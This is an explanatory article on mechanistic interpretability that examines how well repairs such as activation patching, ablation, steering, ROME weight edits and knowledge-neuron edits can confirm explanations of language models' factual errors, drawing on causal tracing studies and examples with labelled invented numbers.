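# Testing explanations of language models' factual errors by repairing the blamed components

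## How a model recalls a fact, and what a repair can show

Large language models sometimes get facts wrong, for example by completing "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney." Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to trace such errors to a component, which can be a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or any other part that they can change separately. Their diagnosis is a claim that a specific component caused the wrong answer by failing in a specific way.

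The obvious way to test a diagnosis is to repair the blamed component and check whether the model's answer for the capital of Australia changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra". A corrected answer doesn't prove the diagnosis right, because many different changes to a model can produce it, including changes to parts unrelated to the fault. To see why, we need to know roughly how a model recalls a capital city.

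### From prompt to answer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which the layers of the model update by addition. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). If x stands for the residual stream at one position, a for the attention block's output and m for the MLP block's, then layer ℓ computes

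x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes the weighted average of the vectors there, transforms it, and adds the result to the current position's vector. An MLP block works on each position separately. Its neurons respond to patterns in the position's vector, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the strength of the neuron's response.

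*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes each property of a token as a slider, which attention heads and MLP blocks move as the token passes through the layers. For example, in a sentence about Michael Jordan that should end in "basketball", one head brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP block there can then set the basketball slider, and another head carries that setting to the end of the sentence.

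At the last position, after the final layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top answer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that each logit is a sum because the residual stream is a sum. If we treat a final rescaling step as fixed, the logit of "Canberra" is the sum of contributions from all the heads, all the MLP blocks and the original token vector. Much of the difficulty with repairs arises because so many components contribute to the same logit.

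### Subject enrichment and answer extraction

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly and disabled parts of its computation to see which ones the answers depended on.

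Stopping the last position from attending to the subject (here "Australia") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words, which express the relation ("the capital of"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

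To see what the subject's vector contained by then, they used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate state with the model's output layer to show which tokens score highest. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This accumulation of attributes is called subject enrichment, and it depends mainly on early MLP blocks. Zeroing these blocks over ten consecutive layers in GPT-2 cut the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while zeroing attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

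The last step, answer extraction, selects one attribute from the many. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block added to the last position a vector whose top token, under the logit lens, was the model's final answer. For MLP blocks, the figure was 31.3%. That token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than copy the top-ranked token. For the Australian prompt, early MLP blocks would therefore add Canberra, Sydney, English and many other attributes at the position of "Australia", and later heads would move "Canberra" to the last position.

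This two-stage account has limits. The logit lens is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. The account may also depend on the model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP blocks in GPT and LLaMA models but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so it is a further hypothesis that wrong answers come from a failure in one of the same two stages. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) adopt this hypothesis in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, where they sort errors into failures of enrichment and failures of extraction.

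### Four claims inside a diagnosis

"This head caused the error" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

- The component carries the information. From its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) an observer can tell which answer is coming, or whether the answer will be right.
- The component is necessary. Take it away and the behaviour disappears.
- The component is sufficient. Put it into the right state, leave the rest alone, and the behaviour appears.
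- The component's failure caused this error. On this prompt it did something other than what it does when the model succeeds, and had it worked normally the answer would have been right.

Only the claim about failure is a full diagnosis. A head can carry the information without any later component using it. It can also be necessary for every capital-city answer and still have worked correctly on the prompt about Australia, just as a car needs its battery but may have stopped because it ran out of petrol.

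*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when it alone is active. However, its test transplants one activation into a run where the rest of the network still operates. This shows only that the component is enough when the rest of the network is also active, which is a weaker claim.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims of this kind by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. A finding that a component carries information is an association. The average effect of changing a component, over a set of prompts, is an interventional finding. What would have happened on one particular prompt is a counterfactual, which they regard as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strict for the mechanical part of the question, because a researcher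 can rerun the failed prompt with one activation changed and everything else fixed. But a rerun cannot establish which value the component should have had to count as working normally.

Papers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than their evidence supported. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They summarize the problem as "Validation is not identification," meaning that a good test score does not show which mechanism produced it.

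### Six ways to change a component

Restoring an activation is the intervention closest to an actual repair. It is a form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of copying one activation from the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the output shifts toward "Paris". To apply this to an error, a researcher saves the activations from a run that succeeds, such as one on a rewording of the Australian prompt that yields "Canberra". The researcher then runs the failing prompt and records the logits. Finally, the researcher runs the failing prompt again, replaces the blamed head's activation with the saved one, lets all later layers compute as usual, and compares the new logits with the recorded ones.

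Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, classify patching a good activation into a bad run as a test of sufficiency. They also warn that an activation saved from a late layer already reflects everything that went right in earlier layers, so restoring a late head can bring back the effect of an early MLP block, which is then wrongly attributed to the head. An unchanged output doesn't rule out a component, although *PatchLens* treats it as a sign that the information is elsewhere. If the answer requires two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, even though both belong to the mechanism.

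Amplifying means multiplying a component's output by some factor, say two. If this corrects the answer, the output already pointed toward the right token, which supports the claim that the component carries the information. But the correction doesn't show that the output was originally too weak. Large factors are also a concern because they create values the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply values by as much as 15.

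Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average over many prompts, or to noise. On prompts that the model gets right, it tests whether the component is necessary for right answers. On a failing prompt, it tests whether the component is necessary for the error. If the model answers "Canberra" once the head is ablated, the head's output was necessary for the error. Both tests can make an important head look unimportant if other components can do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the usual ones, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Choe and colleagues found a related disagreement between methods in the Qwen models. Restoring early attention activations had a large effect on the answer, but severing them had almost none. A harsher knockout across five layers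 agreed with the restoration result. They attribute the disagreement to the severing method suppressing too little, though redundant routes to the answer could produce the same pattern.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. A common method is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts (such as false statements) from the average on another (such as true ones), then add some multiple of the difference at every use. When steering works, it shows that this direction is sufficient to change the output. Joshi and colleagues call the vector a control handle, and they deny that a handle proves the model computes with the concept the vector is named after. Researchers add the same vector regardless of what went wrong on a given prompt, so steering alone reveals almost nothing about why the model answered "Sydney".

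Editing weights changes the model permanently. Researchers choose a block, often with a patching method such as causal tracing, and alter its parameters until the prompt yields "Canberra". A successful edit shows that changing this block is enough to produce that answer, but not that the block's old weights were defective, because a new association can override a fault elsewhere.

The last method, answer insertion, supplies the correct answer, or a direction computed from it, instead of restoring the failed computation. The crudest version adds the output matrix's vector for "Canberra" to the residual stream just before the logits. A large enough multiple of this vector makes any model output "Canberra", whatever the fault, so success supports none of the four claims about a component. If the insertion happens at an early layer, a correct answer does show that the later layers can carry the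 inserted signal to the output. Restoration can unintentionally become answer insertion, because a head's activation at the last position, saved from a run that was about to output "Canberra", may mostly encode that answer.

### Sydney, Canberra and a random head

The numbers in this example are invented. On the failing prompt, "Sydney" has a logit of 9.0 and "Canberra" has 8.2. A researcher blames one attention head and replaces its activation with the one from a successful run. This raises "Canberra" by 1.1 to 9.3 and leaves "Sydney" unchanged, so the model now answers correctly.

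The researcher then runs a matched control, which applies the same intervention to other components or directions of equal number, size and depth. Here the control is a change of equal size at one head picked at random from the same layer. It raises the score for "Canberra" by 0.9 to 9.1, which again makes it the model's top answer.

| Intervention (invented numbers) | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Answer |
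|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 9.0 | Sydney |
| Restore the blamed head (+1.1) | 9.3 | 9.0 | Canberra |
| Equal change at a random head (+0.9) | 9.1 | 9.0 | Canberra |
| Equal change at a random head, other outcome (+0.1) | 8.3 | 9.0 | Sydney |

With a control of 0.9, the researcher can learn almost nothing about the blamed head from the correction, because the model needed a push of more than 0.8 and the random head also supplied one. The blamed head's push was only 0.2 larger, a difference that could easily be chance when the comparison rests on a single random head. The control may be this high because many heads in a successful run carry "Canberra", or because almost any disturbance to this layer favours that answer.

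If the random head had added only 0.1, "Sydney" would have remained the top answer, and the blamed head's effect would have been eleven times the random head's. If that result held across many random heads and prompts, it would be good evidence that the blamed head has a special influence on the answer and that restoring it is sufficient to correct the answer. It would still not show that the head had malfunctioned.

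The fix rate, the share of wrong answers an intervention corrects, doesn't distinguish 1.1 from 0.9. It is the same for both interventions here, and both would score zero on a prompt where "Canberra" trailed by 3.0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that right-or-wrong scoring can attribute the whole effect to whichever contributor pushes the total over the threshold. They prefer to measure the difference between the two logits and to check each logit separately, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the logit for "Sydney" without raising the one for "Canberra".

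### Why the corrected answer cannot decide

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the blamed head normally contributes 1.6 to "Canberra" but contributes only 0.5 on the failing prompt. Restoring it adds the missing 1.1. The shortfall could have two causes. In the first case, the position of "Australia" held the right information, but the head attended to the wrong place. In the second, an early MLP block failed to add "Canberra" to the subject's vector, and the head correctly passed on what little it received. The final logits are 9.3 and 9.0 in both cases. The restoration repaired the fault in the first case but only bypassed it in the second, where the MLP block is still broken and the transplanted activation supplied what it failed to add. Feeding the head its inputs from the successful run would distinguish the two cases, because only a sound head would then return to 1.6 without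 having its output restored.

In a third scenario, the head contributes its usual 1.6, but some other component contributes 1.1 less than usual. The researcher amplifies the head until it contributes 2.7, and the logits again come to 9.3 and 9.0.

The top answer is the one with the larger total. The model wrongly answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" when the contributions to "Canberra" minus those to "Sydney" add up to less than zero. Raising any term in this sum far enough makes it positive, and one observation of the total cannot show which term was at fault.

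A bypass can even run through components that the model never uses on ordinary text. Grant and colleagues showed this in a tiny network with three hidden units and two classes of input, A and B. When they added the average difference between the classes to the two B inputs, the network classified both as A. One flipped through a unit that real A inputs also activate, and the other flipped entirely through a unit that stays at zero for every real A, a difference that can't be seen from the output alone.

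How often this happens in real language models is uncertain. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted silent pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew when an intervention relied on one. Their tasks were grammatical agreement and pronoun gender rather than facts. On the pronoun task, they used an optimiser to search for an effective direction. For the three kinds of planted pathway that drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the optimiser's successes ran mainly through the planted pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions relied on units in abnormal states, and none of those from plain activation patching did. This is some reassurance about repairs that copy a real activation, but much less about repairs trained to produce the right answer. The check for abnormal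 units also caught no more than 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when each unit in a planted pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal.

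## Causal tracing and weight edits in GPT-J

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where a language model stores a fact, then changed the fact there with a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The edits worked well, and the researchers took this as evidence that they had accurately understood where and how the model stores facts.

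*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Edits succeeded at nearly every layer tested, whether or not tracing had pointed to it. GPT-J is now a very old model, but researchers still dispute what a successful edit proves.

### Restoring one state at a time

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching with three runs. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the right answer is "Seattle".

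1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal spread of these vectors, which usually destroys the answer.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts back one saved state, at one token position and one layer.

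The effect of the restored state is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise cut GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A state that raised the probability to 0.301 would have an indirect effect of 0.3.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. When the researchers restored a low-layer state but held the MLP blocks above it at their corrupted values, most of the recovery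 disappeared, so the low layers had been acting through those blocks.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the last position. Geva and colleagues describe the same process in more detail, as enrichment and extraction. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of its middle MLP layers.

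Causal tracing has two limits as a method for diagnosing errors. First, it needs a clean run that produces the right answer, and a prompt that the model completes with "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" doesn't provide one. Second, the fault it repairs is artificial. The researcher damages the subject's input vectors and leaves the MLP blocks intact, yet restoring the output of a few MLP blocks recovers much of the probability of the right answer. The trace therefore identifies places where restoring an output can recover the right answer, and these can be far from the fault.

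### Rewriting one matrix

An MLP block has two main matrices. The first produces the activations of the neurons, and the second, W, converts them into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the neuron activations k are the key and the output Wk is the value. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME changes the value W returns for one key, in three steps.

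1. Find the key k\*. ROME averages the neuron activations at the last subject token over about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. Find the value v\*. An optimiser searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when the block produces it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. Change W so that k\* returns v\*.

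The last step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C measures which neuron activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*, as required. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, so it barely changes for keys that have little in common with k\*.

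Causal tracing had identified MLP blocks in the early and middle layers at the last subject token, so ROME applies its edit there. The default for GPT-J is layer 6. MEMIT, a successor that can edit many facts at once, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own dataset of false statements to insert. In GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of 2,000 cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. When they tried ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL, the edits carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified.

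But the second step of ROME is answer insertion. The optimiser starts from the desired answer and accepts any vector that produces it, so the edit could succeed even if the model had stored the old fact somewhere else. The edit is also narrower than a change of belief, since Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" needs a separate edit.

### Tracing scores against edit success

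Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether differences between individual facts matter, for example whether a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 is easier to edit there than a fact with a weak one. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

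For each fact and layer, they computed the share of the lost probability that restoring the MLP outputs recovered. They then edited the fact with ROME at that layer and measured the result with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

In this formula, p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised p to 1.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

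They also fitted regressions to measure the share of variation in rewrite scores that each factor explained (R-squared). This was 0.947 for the choice of edit layer alone, 0.016 for the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 for both together, so adding the tracing effect to the edit layer explained another 0.1% of the variance.

### Five ways to edit a fact

Inserting a false answer might be the wrong task for testing a method that recovers true ones. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing problems, some closer to tracing. They tried four editing methods on all five problems: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table uses their example prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

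| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | R-squared from layer alone (ROME) | Most that tracing added (any method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Raise "Sweden" | 0.947 | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Lower "Spain" | 0.857 | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Raise "Spain" | 0.880 | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Raise "Spain" when the subject is noisy | 0.422 | 0.032 |

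Fact forcing uses the same noise and target as causal tracing, and it is the only problem where tracing helped noticeably. The gain was 3.2% with fine-tuning of five layers and 0.3% with ROME. Even for fact forcing, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer that tracing indicated.

None of these edits repairs a real error, because GPT-J already completed all 652 facts correctly. Error injection and tracing reversal replace the right answer with another one, and erasure suppresses it. Amplification comes closest to a repair, since it strengthens the right answer on an ordinary prompt, and there tracing did not improve the prediction of ROME's rewrite score. Fact forcing does start from a damaged prompt, but the researchers caused the damage. The study therefore shows that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit facts the model already gets right, and leaves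 open whether some other diagnosis could guide the repair of facts it gets wrong.

### Was there anything left to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. If almost every edit succeeds, a tracing score has little variation to predict. The correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 reflects small differences between scores near the maximum.

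The same ceiling makes the R-squared of 0.947 less impressive than it looks. Hase and colleagues report that predicting scores from the layer alone gave a root mean squared error of 0.073. Combined with the R-squared, this implies that the scores had a total variance of about 0.10. If ROME scored close to 0 at layer 28, the last layer, and about 0.98 at the eight other layers, that gap alone would produce a variance of about 0.095, roughly everything that the layer explains. The high R-squared therefore mostly reflects the failure of edits at the last layer.

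The main finding holds despite this objection, because in other measurements the layer left more variance for tracing to explain. When Hase and colleagues scored ROME's edits on reworded prompts, the edited layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For ROME in tracing reversal, adding tracing raised the explained variance from 29.4% to 31.0%. About 70% of the variance remained unexplained in both cases, and a useful tracing score should have explained more of it.

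They also checked whether GPT-J might spread each fact across every layer. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing still added only 0.2%. Results were similar with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, with tracing effects taken only from the last subject token, and with a localization method that zeroes activations instead of restoring them.

ROME edits at layers 1, 13 and 25, which are matched controls for the edit at layer 6, succeed almost as often as it does. Success at layer 6 therefore can't show that the model had stored the fact there.

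### Why an edit works in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing measures which states carry information about the answer while the model runs, while editing tests where a change to the weights will alter the answer. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at earlier or later layers.

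This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers, so it doesn't completely overturn their theory, but it does undercut their use of edits to confirm the trace. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with the finding that edits work better on average at the last subject token than at other positions.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way an edit can succeed in the wrong place. When an intervention changes a layer's activations along a single direction, that direction can combine two parts that are harmless on their own: one that varies from prompt to prompt but is cancelled by the next matrix, and one that would affect the output but normally stays constant.

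The paper illustrates this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. For x = 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching in the value from a run with x = 3 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally changes the hidden state to (2, 1, 1) and the output to 3. This matches the network's normal output for x = 3, but the patch produces it through the second unit, which is always 0 when the network runs unpatched.

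In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to an intervention of this kind. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores, rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. On a separate task about people's names, they found such a direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. ROME can still be a good editor, since an edit is allowed to open a new route, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact.

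### Tracing after 2023

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select the range of layers for MEMIT in six models, and reports that the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients to choose layers instead, on the grounds that tracing scores predict edit success poorly.

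Newer comparisons of layer averages give mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words rather than writing from left to right. Across groups of layers, the rank correlation between tracing scores and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers with low tracing scores. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is probably not specific to causal tracing.

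*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with a default of editing the last three, in a Gemma 3 model that handles images and text. Edits succeeded in 95.2% of cases with tracing and 94.8% with the default. On a stricter test of generalization, tracing scored 75.0% and the default 70.9%, but tracing did slightly worse on the matching test of side effects.

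Causal tracing gives unstable results for single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The broad 2022 finding that MLP blocks at the subject contribute to recall in GPT-style models has held up, but traces have not proved reliable for choosing the best layer for a particular fact.

### Edits aimed at the lookup stage

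Other ways of locating a mechanism may be more useful for editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that score components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, from methods that identify the stage a component belongs to. They expected output-based methods to favour extraction components, which are close to the output. Editing those components could change the answer but leave the old fact intact in earlier ones.

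They therefore looked for the MLP layers that perform subject enrichment, which they call fact lookup. For athletes and their sports, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and chose the layers where its accuracy at naming the sport rose sharply. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly and then the MLP blocks that feed into them. They fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and matched the number of trainable parameters across components selected by fact lookup, by tracing and at random.

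The differences appeared when Guo and colleagues tested more than the original prompt. After they assigned new sports to individual athletes, only the fact-lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the alternatives by more than 40%. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge after tracing-based edits, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Classifiers could still identify the old sport from the early layers of models with tracing-based edits, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%.

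This is good evidence that the location of an edit matters, and it contradicts Hase and colleagues less than it first appears to. Guo and colleagues also found that tracing-based edits often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Hase and colleagues tested reworded prompts, but kept the same sentence-completion format and didn't try retraining. An edit can pass those tests even if the model can still retrieve the old fact by another route.

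When Guo and colleagues edited the models to say that all the players of one sport play golf, however, most methods performed about equally, with fact lookup slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. The retraining test was informative only for the individual athletes, because the old answers were too easy or too hard to relearn in the other tasks. Like Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues overwrote facts that the models had right. Their tests could also be applied to repairs of real errors, where a correction that holds in a new question format would be better evidence for the explanation than one that works only on the failing prompt.

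### Swapping weights instead of activations

A saved activation also depends on what earlier layers computed, so activation patching is a poor way to find where a model stores knowledge. Two recent methods avoid this problem by transplanting weights. Both need two versions of a model, one that has a capability and one that lacks it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copy the weights of a single attention head or neuron from a specialised model into its base model and run both on the same input. They score the component by the share of the gap it closes:

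effect = (F(base with transplanted weights) − F(base)) / (F(specialised) − F(base))

F measures how closely an internal state matches a direction associated with following the instruction. The weights that supplied the signal tended to be in shallow layers, while attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed it. The experiments concern instruction following, so they don't establish that factual recall is divided among layers in the same way.

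In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained four models on invented film credits, with 1,000 sets of facts in each dataset. They then ran the original models on sentences about the films and swapped in the trained weights only at chosen token positions. Only the trained models contain the credits, so the knowledge missing from the originals must lie somewhere in the weights that training changed.

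Using the trained weights only at the first actor's name and the last token nearly restored the trained model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else left it near zero. An answer counted as right if it was among the model's top five tokens. In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. Trained weights at the name could enrich the subject so that the original model's later layers could extract the answer. Trained weights at the last token could recall the answer from a name processed by the original model, which lacked the fact.

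In Gemma and Llama 3, recall at the last token relied mainly on attention's output matrix and on MLP blocks in the last quarter of the layers. This differs from the usual account, which attributes extraction mainly to attention. The pattern also appeared when Gemma was trained on Wikipedia articles about 20 real films, though each location was less effective by itself.

These experiments come closer to a true repair than ROME does, because the transplanted weights come from a model that learned the fact by training. Even so, correcting the answer doesn't identify a single fault. The original model lacks the knowledge in both places, and supplying it in only one can be enough to produce the right name. The method also requires a version of the model that already answers correctly. It can show where training stored a new fact, but not why a model fails to recall a fact it learned long ago.

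## Knowledge neurons and rephrased questions

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so blaming a whole layer for one wrong fact is imprecise. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) traced individual facts to about four neurons each, which they called knowledge neurons. They studied BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it.

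If a fact depends on four particular neurons, those four should matter however someone words the question. Later studies tested this and often found different neurons for different wordings of the same fact.

### Scoring each neuron

Dai and colleagues gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every MLP neuron at the position of the blank. Let P(v) be the probability of the right answer, "Dublin", when one neuron's activation is set to v and everything else stays as it was. Let w̄ be the activation that the neuron normally has on this prompt, and P′ the slope of P. The neuron's attribution score is

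Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

A neuron's score is the average slope of the probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, multiplied by that normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Integrating a slope gives the total change, so the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if this one neuron were set to zero. If it would fall from 0.40 to 0.37, the score is 0.03.

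They then filtered the neurons. For each prompt, they kept those that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. Each fact had about nine prompts on average, and they kept only the neurons that recurred in most of them, assuming that the others respond to grammar or to particular words. They first set the required share of prompts at 70%, then adjusted it for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The result was an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model, a number that is small partly because they chose that target range.

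### Suppressing, amplifying and rewriting

Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When they chose the most active neurons instead, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling lowered it by 1.27%.

The suppression result is weaker support than it looks, because the attribution score already measures the effect of setting a neuron to zero, so neurons chosen by that score will usually show the effect. Amplification is a more independent test, since the score covers only activations up to the normal level. But a commenter in a forum thread that shares the paper's title, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, points out that any neuron would pass this test if small changes in its activation strongly affect the output on these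 prompts, whether or not it stores anything.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts that BERT got right. They altered the vector that each knowledge neuron adds to the residual stream, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they altered the same number of random neurons.

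This is answer insertion, and random neurons are a poor control for it. Most of them are probably nearly inactive on the prompt, so rewriting their vectors would have almost no effect. The forum reply predicts that the same edit to any active neuron would push the answer in the same direction. A matched control would use equally active neurons.

The paper's best evidence that knowledge neurons carry information related to a fact comes from ordinary sentences collected from the web. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked), but only 0.019 on sentences that mentioned the subject alone. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and hardly at all to a sentence about enjoying Dublin.

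### Neurons for plural words

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "those horses". The procedure identified the same neuron in BERT for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It identified another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that".

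These agreement patterns were as localized as facts. One measure of localization is the share of prompts in which a neuron has to recur for the procedure to keep two to five neurons. This threshold ranged from 62% to 78% for six agreement patterns and from 52% to 81% for six factual relations. The neurons for both were also in the same upper layers.

Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, and most singular ones more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that tends to appear before plural nouns but can also precede singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold "token expression patterns", which partly reflect how often words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

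I don't think the grammar result alone refutes Dai and colleagues, since a model could store both facts and grammar in small groups of neurons.

The procedure also returns a few neurons for patterns that are not facts, so finding a few neurons that matter for a fact is weaker evidence that the fact is stored in them.

### A higher probability for the same wrong answer

Editing the grammar neurons rarely changed which word BERT preferred, flipping at most 5.2% of its choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite reliability scores of 1.66% to 47.86% from *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Reliability is the share of edits after which the new answer is the model's top answer. Yao and colleagues applied the knowledge-neuron edit to GPT-J and the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL, using CounterFact and the question-answering dataset ZsRE.

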